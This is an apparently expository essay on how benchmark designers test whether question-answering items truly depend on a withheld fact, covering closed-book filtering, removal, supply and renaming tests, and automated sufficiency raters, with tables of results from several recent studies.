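The cases are invented, so the models could not have remembered the answers. They must have got them from the wording, the options, general knowledge of how investigations go, or luck. The program lists a support set from the case for each question, so by design the questions depend logically on the file. Even so, models answered some of them without it during filtering.

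Requiring two correct answers out of three makes the filter less likely to remove good items because of lucky guesses. If all three models guessed at random on a question with six options, at least two would be right about 7% of the time, while at least one would be right 42% of the time. But the rule also lets more bad items through. If each model independently has a 20% chance of answering an item correctly without the file, the filter removes it only about 10% of the time.

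Arya also told the models to abstain unless they were confident, and counted abstentions as not correct. For single-answer questions with six options, the prompt said that a wrong answer would lose 0.2 points. With that penalty, a random guess gains nothing on average, which is another way to correct for chance. Together, these choices make it likely that most of the 190 questions deserved removal, but also that others with milder flaws remain.

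The main evaluation included five models that were not used in the filter, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5. One of these models may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the file.

### Whether the solver may guess

Instructions about guessing can greatly change a closed-book score. Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, tested this while evaluating a new kind of web search. They gave GPT-5-mini questions from three benchmarks with no source, under two prompts, and compared the results with those of their full search system. One of the benchmarks, LOONG, consists of questions about company filings. They divided these questions into those about a single figure and those that compare several companies.

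| Questions | Told not to use its own knowledge | Told to use its own knowledge | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG, single figure | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG, comparison | 0% | 6% | 63% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The second column of scores shows that GPT-5-mini could answer two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions from memory. The first column alone would make all four sets of questions seem to depend on their sources.

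The paper calls the two conditions "no-guess" and "best-guess", but the model doesn't have to guess in either. Under the no-guess prompt, it must not use its own knowledge and must reply that there is not enough context. A score of zero here mainly shows that the model followed instructions. Under the best-guess prompt, it must answer from its own knowledge, but reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know.

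The 6% score on the comparison questions suggests that GPT-5-mini often declined to answer. Most of these questions ask which of a few companies, at most nine, had the highest value of something. If the question names the companies, a random pick would be right at least one time in nine, and usually more often. So even the higher closed-book score probably understates how often a model could be right if it had to answer.

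A model that doesn't answer from memory when given no source may still do so when given part of one. The search system used the same prompt that had scored zero on every set, with the search results added. On HotpotQA, it answered 34 of 100 questions correctly even though the search had missed some of the annotated evidence. For 8 of those 34, the retrieved text did not contain the answer. For example, the system correctly named Michael Redgrave as the narrator of a series about a British museum, though the search had found none of the evidence for that question. The model had apparently used its memory despite the instruction not to.

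*LiveBrowseComp* instead tells models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. Each model also gets four attempts, and one correct answer is enough. Under these conditions, six larger models averaged 26.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-5-mini scored zero. The models, prompts and number of attempts all differ, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the higher score. But the claim that models can't answer these questions without the source means little unless the model, prompt and number of attempts are given.

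When looking for bad items, it is safer to require an answer and then correct for chance. The aim is to find any way of reaching the gold answer without the source, and a way can go unnoticed if the model declines to answer. Once the benchmark is public, solvers may well guess, especially if a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention. Allowing abstention makes sense when testing how a model will behave for users who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

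### Removing everything, removing one fact or replacing it

So far, the solver has usually had no source, and otherwise has had the whole source. This is the wrong comparison for an item meant to depend on one fact. Suppose the source for the one-county version of the Venn item states that Venn is buried in Tarrick, that Tarrick is in Ashmere, and that Ashmere is the island's only county. A researcher who wants to know whether the question depends on Tarrick's county could change the source in three ways.

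| Change | What the solver receives | What a careful solver does |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole source | Only the question | Can't answer |
| Remove one fact | Venn's village and the island's only county | Answers "Ashmere" by elimination |
| Replace the fact with a distractor | The same, plus "Tarrick's ferry sails to the county of Corrin" | Answers "Ashmere", if the distractor doesn't mislead it |

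Removing the whole source shows that the solver needs something in it, but not which fact. Here, the item would pass a closed-book test even though the answer follows without the sentence about Tarrick's county. Removing only that sentence reveals this, because the solver can still work out the answer from the rest of the source.

For a knowledge-stress item, the writer has already removed the fact, so giving the solver the item unchanged is the one-fact test. A closed-book test of the same item can still help explain a correct answer. If a model answers "Hampshire" to the Meitner question, the closed-book test shows whether it needed the sentence about Bramley.

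A test that removes a fact has to remove every copy of it. BrowseComp-Plus gives each question a set of documents, and Chen, Bilal and colleagues report that the answer typically appears in two of them and sometimes in ten. Their search system had the necessary evidence for 44% of the questions when it had to find every labeled copy, and for 80% when any copy was enough. Deleting only one copy would leave many of these questions as answerable as before.

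Solvers can also answer correctly without facts that seem essential. On the LOONG comparison questions, the search system gave 17 correct answers out of 50 without all the required evidence. In 12 of these cases, the winning company's name was in the retrieved text, but mostly without the figure that made it the winner. In the other 5, even the name was missing, and the system picked the right company from the few in the question.

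In *RECON*, failed searches give a rough idea of how much missing evidence matters. Systems that search the case file answered correctly 20.6% of the time when they found every entry a question required, and 1.3% of the time when they missed at least one. This suggests that most of the filtered questions do depend on their evidence. It isn't a controlled test, though, because systems are more likely to miss evidence on questions that require more entries, and those questions are also harder to answer. The systems also abstained on almost half of the questions. Even with all the evidence, four out of five answers were wrong or missing, so much of the difficulty is reasoning-stress.

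### When distractors do more than hide the fact

Replacing a fact keeps the source about as long and as relevant as before, which avoids some of the problems with deleting passages. But the replacement can also change the solver's answer, and an experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* shows how large this effect can be.

For each question, BrowseComp-Plus includes documents that support the answer, irrelevant documents, and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The researchers deleted all the supporting documents and let six models search the rest. They compared the results with the same models' closed-book scores, again with four attempts per question.

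| Model | Closed-book | Search without the supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

With the documents deleted, every model did much worse than in the closed-book test, where it had no documents at all. Missing information can't explain this drop of 20 points, because the models had everything they had in the closed-book test, plus a search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to the hard negatives, which seem to have drawn models away from answers they could have given from memory.

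The prompts may explain some of the difference. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to a best guess, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. Models were therefore more likely to give a guess in the closed-book test than after a search that found no support for it.

Whatever the causes, a researcher who ran only the search test would have greatly overestimated how much these questions depend on the deleted documents. The same could happen with the Meitner item. A model that can correctly place her grave in Hampshire from memory might answer "Surrey" when given a page about the Bramley in Surrey, and a researcher could mistake that failure for evidence that the question depends on the withheld fact. Running a closed-book test as well would show that the model could answer correctly from memory.

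### Looking for another route

Reviewers can search for other ways to reach the answer instead of watching solvers fail. *LiveBrowseComp* had people do this for its new questions, each of which is supposed to depend on a fact from the previous 90 days.

The question writers recorded the web pages that led to each answer. For every page from the last 90 days, a reviewer then searched for an older page with the same information. If the reviewer found an older substitute for every recent page, the question didn't depend on recent facts, and the researchers discarded it. Three reviewers did this independently for each question, and a fourth compared their results.

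This is closer to the definition of dependence than a closed-book test, because it looks for other support sets and doesn't rely on what a particular model knows. It also agrees with the models' near-zero scores on the new questions without search. People with web search solved 31% of the new questions, compared with 30% of the older BrowseComp questions.

But the reviewers looked for substitutes for each page on the writer's route, not for different routes. In the one-county version of the Venn item, a reviewer who found no other page giving Tarrick's county might keep the question without noticing that the island has only one county.

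One example question in *LiveBrowseComp* may have this kind of gap. It asks for the name of a software product with a newly reported security flaw, and the answer is WorkTime. The question also hints at the product's name and describes its maker as a Canadian company whose name includes a word for a nest-building bird. Someone who recognizes the company could probably name the product without knowing about the flaw, which is the only recent fact in the question.

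## Supplying the fact or changing the names

When a solver fails without a piece of information, the failure alone doesn't show why, but two other tests help to explain it. A supply test adds the missing fact to the source and repeats the question to see whether the solver now succeeds. A renaming test replaces real names with invented ones, so that memory of real people and places can't help. For the Meitner item, a supply test would add "This Bramley is in Hampshire", and a renaming test would turn it into something like the Venn item.

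### KRUX: facts from a stronger model

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, ran supply tests on science questions using a method they call KRUX. (They are not the group that built QuestBench.) The benchmarks they used don't list the facts each question needs, so they took the facts from the written reasoning of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 works through the question, then goes back over its reasoning and lists every fact, definition or mechanism as a separate sentence, leaving out anything specific to the question. A weaker model receives this list with the question.

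Li and colleagues' slides include an example question about why an AC motor needs variable voltage when it runs at variable frequency. One of the supplied facts is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency.

The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, along with versions of each that the researchers had trained further on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about math, science or both. These are some of their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, in percent:

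| Model | Without DeepSeek-R1's facts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen, trained on math and science reasoning | 40.8 | 54.5 |
| Llama | 28.1 | 43.6 |
| Llama, trained on math and science reasoning | 39.4 | 54.7 |

Li and colleagues draw three conclusions. One is that missing facts hold these models back more than weak reasoning does. With the supplied facts, the original Qwen scored 47.2%, while the best of its reasoning-trained versions scored 41.6% without them. (The paper describes such gains as at least 10%, which is a relative figure. Here the difference is 5.6 points.)

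They conclude that models trained to reason also benefit from the facts, and use them better than the original models do. This held in almost every comparison. The exception was LabBench, a set of biology tasks, where the original Qwen and its math-trained version did about equally well.

Finally, Li and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model recall what it already knows. The original Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from the math-trained Qwen's reasoning, and 59.0% when given facts from its own. To test whether the math training had taught the model these facts, they turned them into multiple-choice questions. On the questions made from the GPQA facts, the original Qwen got 72.3% right and the math-trained version 73.0%. The original model could therefore recognize about as many of the facts, but it hadn't recalled the useful ones.

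This makes a supply test harder to interpret. If a solver succeeds once it is given the fact, it may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to recall it unaided. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their main results don't separate the two. The difference matters because knowledge-stress requires that the model can't recover the fact from memory. A model that places Meitner's grave in Hampshire only after reading where this Bramley is may already have had the village's location in memory. The Venn item avoids this problem because its village is invented.

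Li and colleagues take the errors that remain after the facts are supplied as a sign of limited reasoning, which is right if those facts are correct and complete. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote the list of facts, so some may be wrong or missing. Models also don't always use the facts they are given. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) supplied models with facts that conflicted with their memory, and found that they sometimes ignored the facts and sometimes used all of them but still reasoned badly.

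### When a supplied fact is also a hint

A solver given a list of relevant facts also learns what to think about. In the motor example, the sentence about voltage and frequency points to the relationship that matters, and finding that relationship is a large part of solving the problem.

A list can even come close to giving the answer. One GPQA question describes a gene therapy and asks which of four structures it does not involve. DeepSeek-R1's list has a sentence about each structure, and two of these sentences describe the structure as playing no direct part in the process, so a solver can narrow four options to two without understanding the therapy. The list from Qwen's own reasoning includes the statement that the process "does not involve R-loops", which is one of the options. Li and colleagues reviewed the facts from 300 pieces of reasoning and found that none gave away any part of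 an answer, so either such cases are rare or their standard was lenient.

As a further check, they mixed each MMLU-Pro question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. The gain for the original Qwen fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and for the original Llama from 12.8 to 10.4. They take the remaining gain as evidence that the facts provide general knowledge and not hints, but the list still included the question's own facts and any hints they contained. The result does show that the models could find useful facts in a longer list.

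*Classroom Final Exam* (2026) uses a better control for this purpose. It breaks the solution to a problem into steps, each with a small question and its answer. A model receives either a whole step or only the small question. The small question hints at the method but leaves out the fact, so comparing the two conditions shows how much of the improvement comes from the hint. For the Meitner item, the hint would be "Which county is this Bramley in?" A model that succeeds with only this hint already had the fact in memory.

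The Venn item has a different weakness. Its withheld fact includes the word "Ashmere", and if that is the only county in the source, a solver could copy it without connecting it to Venn. A writer can prevent this by supplying the counties of several villages, so the solver has to pick out Tarrick's.

### SciReas-Pro: questions that need more thinking

Li and colleagues also tried to collect questions that models miss for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. They started from SciReas, their collection of 15,567 science questions from ten existing benchmarks. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on these questions at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks. The subset SciReas-Pro contains the 1,260 questions that at least one model missed at low effort and solved at high effort. Since a model has the same stored knowledge at both settings, Li and colleagues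 attribute the difference to reasoning.

Thinking also helps models recall facts, as their own results suggest, which weakens this argument. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) instead defines an "execution bottleneck" as a state from which a model could still reach a correct solution by its own reasoning, and a "knowledge bottleneck" as one where more reasoning would not be enough. In practice, it counts one success in a limited number of attempts as a sign of an execution bottleneck. The paper acknowledges that no finite sample can settle whether a solution is out of reach. By this definition, needing long thought to recall a fact is an execution problem, although many people would call it a knowledge problem.

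To validate SciReas-Pro, Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare the wrong low-effort answers with the right high-effort ones and judge what caused the errors. It attributed 91% of them to insufficient reasoning, and the researchers reached the same verdict for 90% of a sample of 80. GPT-4.1 also compared SciReas-Pro questions with questions from the rest of SciReas, one pair at a time, and judged that the SciReas-Pro question needed more reasoning in 71% of pairs.

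These checks can't fully answer the objection about recall, because a model that fails to recall a formula may write something that looks like poor reasoning. However, 1,172 of the 1,260 questions contain numbers that suggest a calculation, and longer thinking helps with calculations for reasons other than recall. The selection also carries over to other models, as the difference between GPT-5 at high and low effort is 3.0 points on SciReas and 12.2 on SciReas-Pro.

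Some questions will be in the subset by luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a question at either effort setting and tries it once at each, there is a 25% chance that it fails at low effort and succeeds at high effort.

### SynthWorlds: the same documents under other names

Unlike a supply test, a renaming test tries to make the solver's memory useless. Gu and colleagues did this on a large scale when they built the parallel documents for SynthWorlds. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and had a language model invent new names of the same type. Related names change together, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They also shifted all dates by 39 years.

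A model then wrote documents about the invented world and afterwards converted them to the real names. This order prevents the model from adding things it remembers about the real places and people. The two sets of documents have essentially the same sentences, apart from names and dates.

Changing the names may not hide who or what a text is about. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a study that removed names from training text, gives the example of a sentence about "the 44th President of the world's most powerful country". Renaming Meitner would achieve little if the source still described her as a physicist who helped to explain nuclear fission. To address this problem, Gu and colleagues told a model that each invented page was a disguised real page and asked it to guess the original. They removed every page whose original it guessed correctly.

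They measure the effect of memory by subtracting the score with invented names from the score with real names, and call the difference the "knowledge advantage gap". The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 scores on 1,200 multi-step questions. In the last row, the model received ten documents, including the two to four it needed, and the rest were irrelevant.

| Condition | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
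|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One search before answering | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Alternating search and reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Needed documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

In the closed-book setting, only memory could have helped GPT-5-mini with the real names. Its score of 0.2 with invented names shows that it could get almost nothing from the wording of the questions.

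Real names no longer helped once the models had the needed documents. The other three models with reported scores did better with invented names, by 5 to 10 points. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of the real world can distract a model from what it is reading. Unfamiliar names therefore don't seem to make documents harder to understand, at least when the documents are this clearly written.

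A single search widened the gap, but part of the gap comes from finding documents, so the increase doesn't show that the model answered more questions from memory. The top five search results included 56.1% of the needed documents in the real world and only 45.0% in the invented one. The search system relied on language models, which may have handled unfamiliar names less well.

In another task, an agent had to get from one page to another by clicking links. GPT-5-mini reached its target 52.3% of the time with real names and 30.6% with invented ones, although it could read the full text of each page in both cases. A page contains only some of the facts that help in choosing a link, and the agent can supply others from memory, such as that Ghent is in Belgium, only when the names are real.

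Renaming doesn't remove shortcuts in the source. In the one-county version of the Venn item, a solver can answer by elimination whatever the names are. A gap of zero therefore shows that memory made no difference to the score, but the solver may still not have used the intended facts.

### SeedRG: replacing the names in existing questions

SynthWorlds required a new set of documents. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead rename the entities in existing benchmark items. Their pipeline, SeedRG, is meant for testing systems that search documents before answering. Such systems are difficult to test if the underlying model can already answer the questions without the documents.

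SeedRG uses GPT-4o-mini to replace each named thing with an unfamiliar one of the same type, in the question, the answer and the documents. A new item then has to pass two checks:

- **Graph check.** The pipeline extracts the facts from the old and new versions as graphs and rejects the new item if the graphs have different shapes. This is supposed to keep the difficulty the same.
- **Leakage filter.** A model attempts the new question three times without documents. If it gets the answer right even once, the pipeline rejects the item and tries other names.

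Liu and colleagues evaluate the results with two measures. "Leakage error" is accuracy without documents, which should be low. "Answerability accuracy" is accuracy with the needed documents minus accuracy without them, which should be high. The simplest index of passage dependence in education research uses the same subtraction.

On HotpotQA, replacing the names cut GPT-5's leakage error from 50.0% to 1.4% and raised its answerability accuracy from 33.8 points to 41.8. By both measures, the new items look better. But adding the two measures together gives accuracy with the needed documents, and this fell from 83.8% to 43.2%. The same happened to a lesser extent with other models and benchmarks:

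| Benchmark and model | Without documents, original | Without documents, renamed | With documents, original | With documents, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 93.2% | 73.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 81.1% | 51.4% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-5 | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| QASC, GPT-5 | 75.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

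One explanation for the drop is that memory had been helping even when the models had the documents. The HotpotQA sample has only 74 questions, and GPT-5 could answer 37 of the originals without any documents. Suppose it also answered those 37 correctly with the documents, purely from memory. It answered 62 correctly with documents, so it would have answered 25 of the other 37 (68%) by reading. If the renamed questions were as easy to read as those 37, GPT-5 should have scored about 68% on them, but it scored 43%. The same calculation predicts 88% for Claude, which scored 73%, and 73% for Gemini, which scored 51%. Memory can account for part of the drop but probably not all of it, unless the questions the models remembered were also much harder to read than the rest.

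The renamed texts may also be harder to follow. The SynthWorlds results count against this, but other evidence is mixed. *MemoReason* (2026) reports significantly lower accuracy when fictitious entities replaced all the real ones in a document. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark about mock politeness, renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions, after excluding 17 that had unresolved problems or answers that depended on a name. Three large models and a smaller one lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average, though they still had all the dialogue and plot information. Those losses, which may come from the models being less able to draw on memory, are much smaller than GPT-5's 40 points.

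Finally, the new documents may not support some of the new answers. Liu and colleagues report no factual inconsistencies, but they count an item as inconsistent only if a model without documents confidently gives an answer that contradicts the new text. This doesn't check whether the new documents support the new answer. If an error changed "Hampshire" to "Ashmere" in the gold answer but to "Ashmoor" in the document, the graph could keep its shape even though the item had no correct answer. The leakage filter would also keep the item, since no model can guess an answer that isn't in the document.

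Claude answered 54 of the 74 renamed questions correctly with the documents, so unless it was lucky, at most 20 are broken. GPT-5 got 42 wrong, which means at least 22 of its failures were on questions that Claude answered correctly. Those failures must have other causes. For example, GPT-5 may have declined to answer more often, or phrased its answers in ways that didn't match the gold answer. Having people answer the 74 questions from the documents would show how many are sound.

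### LastingBench: real names and false facts

A writer can also keep the real names and change the facts. For the Meitner item, the source might place this Bramley in Kent, which would make the gold answer "Kent". A model that answers "Hampshire" from memory would then be wrong.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, do this automatically. They first flag questions that a model may have memorized, which are those that DeepSeek-R1 can answer without the source, fails when the wording changes, or gives the old answer to when a new version contradicts the original. They revised 71% of the HotpotQA questions in their sample by these criteria. For each one, they find the passages with the necessary evidence, confirm that the model can answer from these alone, and generate several rewritten versions that contradict the original facts.

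To choose among the versions, they calculate

score = PPL(q) − PPL(q | C),

where q is the question, C is a rewritten passage and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. They choose the version with the highest score and interpret it as the one that conflicts most with the model's memory. This interpretation is doubtful. PPL(q) is the same for every version, so the rule selects the passage that makes the question least surprising. That seems closer to measuring how well the passage fits the question.

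GPT-4o's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 0.69 to 0.45 after the rewriting. When Fang and colleagues instead had a model choose a random alternative answer and rewrite the evidence to match, GPT-4o scored 0.49, so changing the answer at all caused most of the drop. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.71 to 0.50 with random answers and to 0.42 with the first method.

Fang and colleagues attribute these drops to memorization. But a model might also fail because it treats the source as false, even if it could reason about it. Their own example changes "Dubai" to "Mars". The source may also contradict itself, because the texts are long and other passages may still support the original answer.

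*MemoReason* provides some evidence that such conflicts matter. Replacing only some of the entities in a document left the models with false statements about things they still recognized, and accuracy fell. It partly recovered once more than half of the entities were fictitious. Rewriting facts works well for testing whether a model follows its source when the source conflicts with its memory. Invented names are better for testing whether a question depends on a withheld fact, because the model then has no competing answer in memory.

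### Combining the two tests

The supply and renaming tests are easier to interpret together. A writer can make four versions of each item:

| | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact absent** | Meitner is buried in Bramley. | Venn is buried in Tarrick. |
| **Fact present** | The same, plus "This Bramley is in Hampshire." | The same, plus "Tarrick is in Ashmere." |

One pair of items gives only four answers, any of which could be due to luck, so a researcher would need many pairs. The next table uses made-up percentages to show some patterns the average scores might form.

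| Real, absent | Real, present | Invented, absent | Invented, present | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 95 | The questions depend on the fact, and the solver doesn't know it. |
| 70 | 95 | 0 | 95 | The questions depend on the fact, but the solver often remembers it or the answer. |
| 70 | 95 | 70 | 95 | The question or the rest of the source gives the answer away. |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | The solver lacks the fact, and often fails to use it when it has it. |
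| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | The items are broken, or the reasoning is too hard for the solver. |
| 70 | 95 | 0 | 45 | Memory was helping even with the fact present, or renaming made the items harder or broke some. |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 90 | Memory of the real world interferes with reading. |

A writer of knowledge-stress items wants only the first pattern. In the second, the questions are sound but don't cause knowledge-stress in this solver, as when a solver can recall where Meitner is buried. The one-county version of the Venn item would produce the third pattern.

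Two of the experiments above have scores for all four cells, although they removed all the documents rather than just one fact. In the order of the table, GPT-5-mini scored 21.6, 88.1, 0.2 and 90.1 on SynthWorlds, which resembles the second pattern with a weaker memory. GPT-5 scored 50.0, 83.8, 1.4 and 43.2 on HotpotQA and its SeedRG version, which resembles the sixth pattern.

StressEval's knowledge-stress items keep their real sources, and its scores for them cover only the first cell. A low score in that cell fits four of the seven patterns, including the one for broken items. Adding K0 to each source and asking the questions again would rule out some of those four. If a model still failed most of the questions, missing knowledge couldn't fully explain the low score.

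The real and invented versions also have to match closely. The Meitner and Venn items do not quite match, because only the Meitner item has an ambiguous village name. To fix this, the writer could invent three more Tarricks in other counties and change the withheld fact to "This Tarrick is in Ashmere".

Even the first pattern doesn't prove that the questions depend on the fact. A weak solver could produce the same pattern on items like the two-path version of the Venn item, where the facts about Lowmoor make the withheld fact redundant. A stronger solver would answer correctly in the "invented, absent" cell, which would reveal the second path.

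## Asking reviewers whether the source is enough

Removal, supply and renaming tests need solvers to attempt each item, often many times. A benchmark designer can instead ask a reviewer to judge whether the source is enough to answer the item. Chen and colleagues use language models as reviewers, and *LiveBrowseComp* uses people. A reviewer may notice a shortcut that no tested solver took, but reviewers also make mistakes.

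### What a reviewer can show

Suppose a writer puts "Tarrick is in Ashmere" back into the source of the Venn item, and a reviewer judges the source sufficient. The reviewer can support that judgment by writing out a derivation and letting anyone check each step against the source: Venn is buried in Tarrick, Tarrick is in Ashmere, so Venn is buried in Ashmere.

A reviewer who judges that the withheld fact is necessary cannot offer similar evidence. A derivation that includes the fact proves only that one route to the answer uses it, and the reviewer may have missed another route, such as the one through Lowmoor.

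A reviewer comes closest to proving that the source is not enough by describing a situation in which everything in the source is true but the answer is different, such as one where Tarrick is in Corrin. A constraint solver searches for such situations. A person can do the same with a one-sentence source, but with several pages of text it is hard to be sure that the imagined situation doesn't contradict a sentence somewhere.

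Reviewers may also overlook a missing fact because they already know it. For example, someone from Hampshire who reads that Meitner is buried in Bramley may think of the local village and miss that the source omits the county.

These two mistakes have opposite effects, which also depend on the kind of item:

| Reviewer's mistake | Knowledge-stress item | Reasoning-stress item |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a missing fact from memory | Rejects a good item | Accepts an item that its source can't answer |
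| Overlooks a way to the answer | Accepts an item with a shortcut | Rejects a good item |

For a benchmark of knowledge-stress items, overlooking a route to the answer is a more harmful mistake than filling in the missing fact from memory, which only leads reviewers to reject good items.

### The sufficient-context rater

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) asked people and models to judge incomplete evidence. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did the same for question answering. It calls a source sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the source. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right type, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. The definition doesn't mention the gold answer, so a reviewer can apply it without knowing that answer, and a source that supports a false answer still counts as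 sufficient.

On its own, this is looser than requiring the source to leave exactly one possible answer, but their notes on difficult cases bring it close to that requirement. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It is sufficient if the source adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Similarly, the Meitner source is insufficient because England has several Bramleys. Readers may combine several facts but may not add links of their own. For example, a source that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born.

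To apply the definition automatically, Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one worked example. The model first lists the smaller questions someone would need to answer, including any about the question's assumptions. It then answers them, in effect looking for a derivation, and gives a verdict.

They tested this rater on 115 pairs of questions and sources that people had labeled. Many of the insufficient sources were closely related to the question, so the rater couldn't rely on relevance alone.

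| Method | Accuracy | Needs the gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with a worked example | 93.0% | No |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | 87.8% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | 87.0% | No |
| A model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement | 82.6% | Yes |
| Checking whether the gold answer occurs in the source | 80.9% | Yes |

The best version made eight mistakes, apparently four in each direction. Searching the source for the gold answer does surprisingly well, but it would fail on StressEval's HOP items, such as the Winchester question, because their sources always contain the answer.

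### Errors with sufficient and insufficient sources

Joren and colleagues then looked at how models answered the 115 human-labeled items. The table gives percentages for four of the five models. When the source was sufficient, the remaining responses were abstentions.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
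| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

If the labels and the marking are right, the wrong answers in the second column of figures are cases of reasoning-stress. Those in the last column could be cases of knowledge-stress, but the label records only whether the source is enough, so it can't show whether the model could have recalled the missing fact.

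The rater labeled larger samples from three benchmarks. The stronger models correctly answered 35–62% of the items whose sources it labeled "insufficient". Joren and colleagues found several reasons for this, including memory, lucky guesses on yes/no questions, mistakes by the rater, and questions with "too many hops". One question in the last category is how many cyclists have won all three major women's tours in the same year, and its source includes lists of events and winners. If those lists are complete, the source is sufficient and the rater missed a long derivation.

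This may happen often. The rater judged 55.4% of the MuSiQue sample insufficient, although the sample came from the part of the benchmark where the paragraphs are supposed to contain every needed fact. Raising the limit on source length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference, so cutting the sources doesn't explain the result.

A later test also suggests that such raters struggle with MuSiQue. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) used the same rating method with GPT-4o. The model was 59.5% accurate on the version of MuSiQue that pairs each question with an unanswerable copy, where guessing would get about half right. Mislabeled items seem too rare to explain most of the errors. A rater that is 93% accurate on one set of items can therefore do little better than guessing on another, and reviewers are most likely to overlook a route to the answer when a question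 takes several steps.

A more recent judge does no better than Gemini did on the 115 items. *SkillPager* (2026), a system that selects the relevant parts of written instructions for a task, has a model judge three times whether the selection is sufficient and takes the majority verdict. The verdict agreed with human labels in 82% of 96 cases. Agreement was 85% when the three votes were unanimous, but they had split in half of the cases, so agreement on ordinary cases may be slightly higher than 82%.

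### Naming what is missing

A bare verdict of "insufficient" gives other people nothing to check. Jain and Garimella instead have a model name the missing information and then check whether it is really absent. Their method has three steps:

1. **Propose.** A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answers the question "what information is missing?" five times, with some randomness.
2. **Find a consensus.** A program compares the meanings of the five replies and picks the one most similar to the others. If the replies have too little in common, the method can default to "insufficient".
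3. **Verify.** GPT-4o searches the source for the supposedly missing information. If GPT-4o finds it, the verdict is "sufficient". Otherwise it is "insufficient".

They ask the model five times because its reply can change from run to run. One question is how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the source, the band's earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. In one run the model accepted this figure as the answer, and in another it rejected it because the figure might include other income.

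Some of the test benchmarks already had unanswerable questions. For others, such as HotpotQA, Jain and Garimella made the sources insufficient by deleting the passages marked as support. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of their method and the direct rating method. BBC contains questions about news articles, and FaithEval contains questions whose sources no longer contain the relevant detail.

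| Benchmark | Direct judgment | Propose, then verify | The same, with strict checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 85.2 | – |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 87.8 | 89.3 | – |
| MuSiQue, answerable part | 64.9 | 71.9 | – |
| MuSiQue, with unanswerable copies | 59.5 | 72.1 | – |
| BBC | 63.9 | 78.8 | – |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 57.6 | 90.2 |

The method helps most on MuSiQue and on open-ended questions, and hardly at all on HotpotQA. On the last two benchmarks it did much worse than direct judgment until the researchers told the verifier to accept only explicit statements. They explain this by saying that sufficiency is a matter of degree, and that some applications allow reasonable inferences while others don't. This is true, but in one of their examples the verifier simply made a mistake. The question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of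 Victoria. After someone deleted the statement that the government owns them, the source listed only the companies that run trains, and the verifier mistook the operators for the owners.

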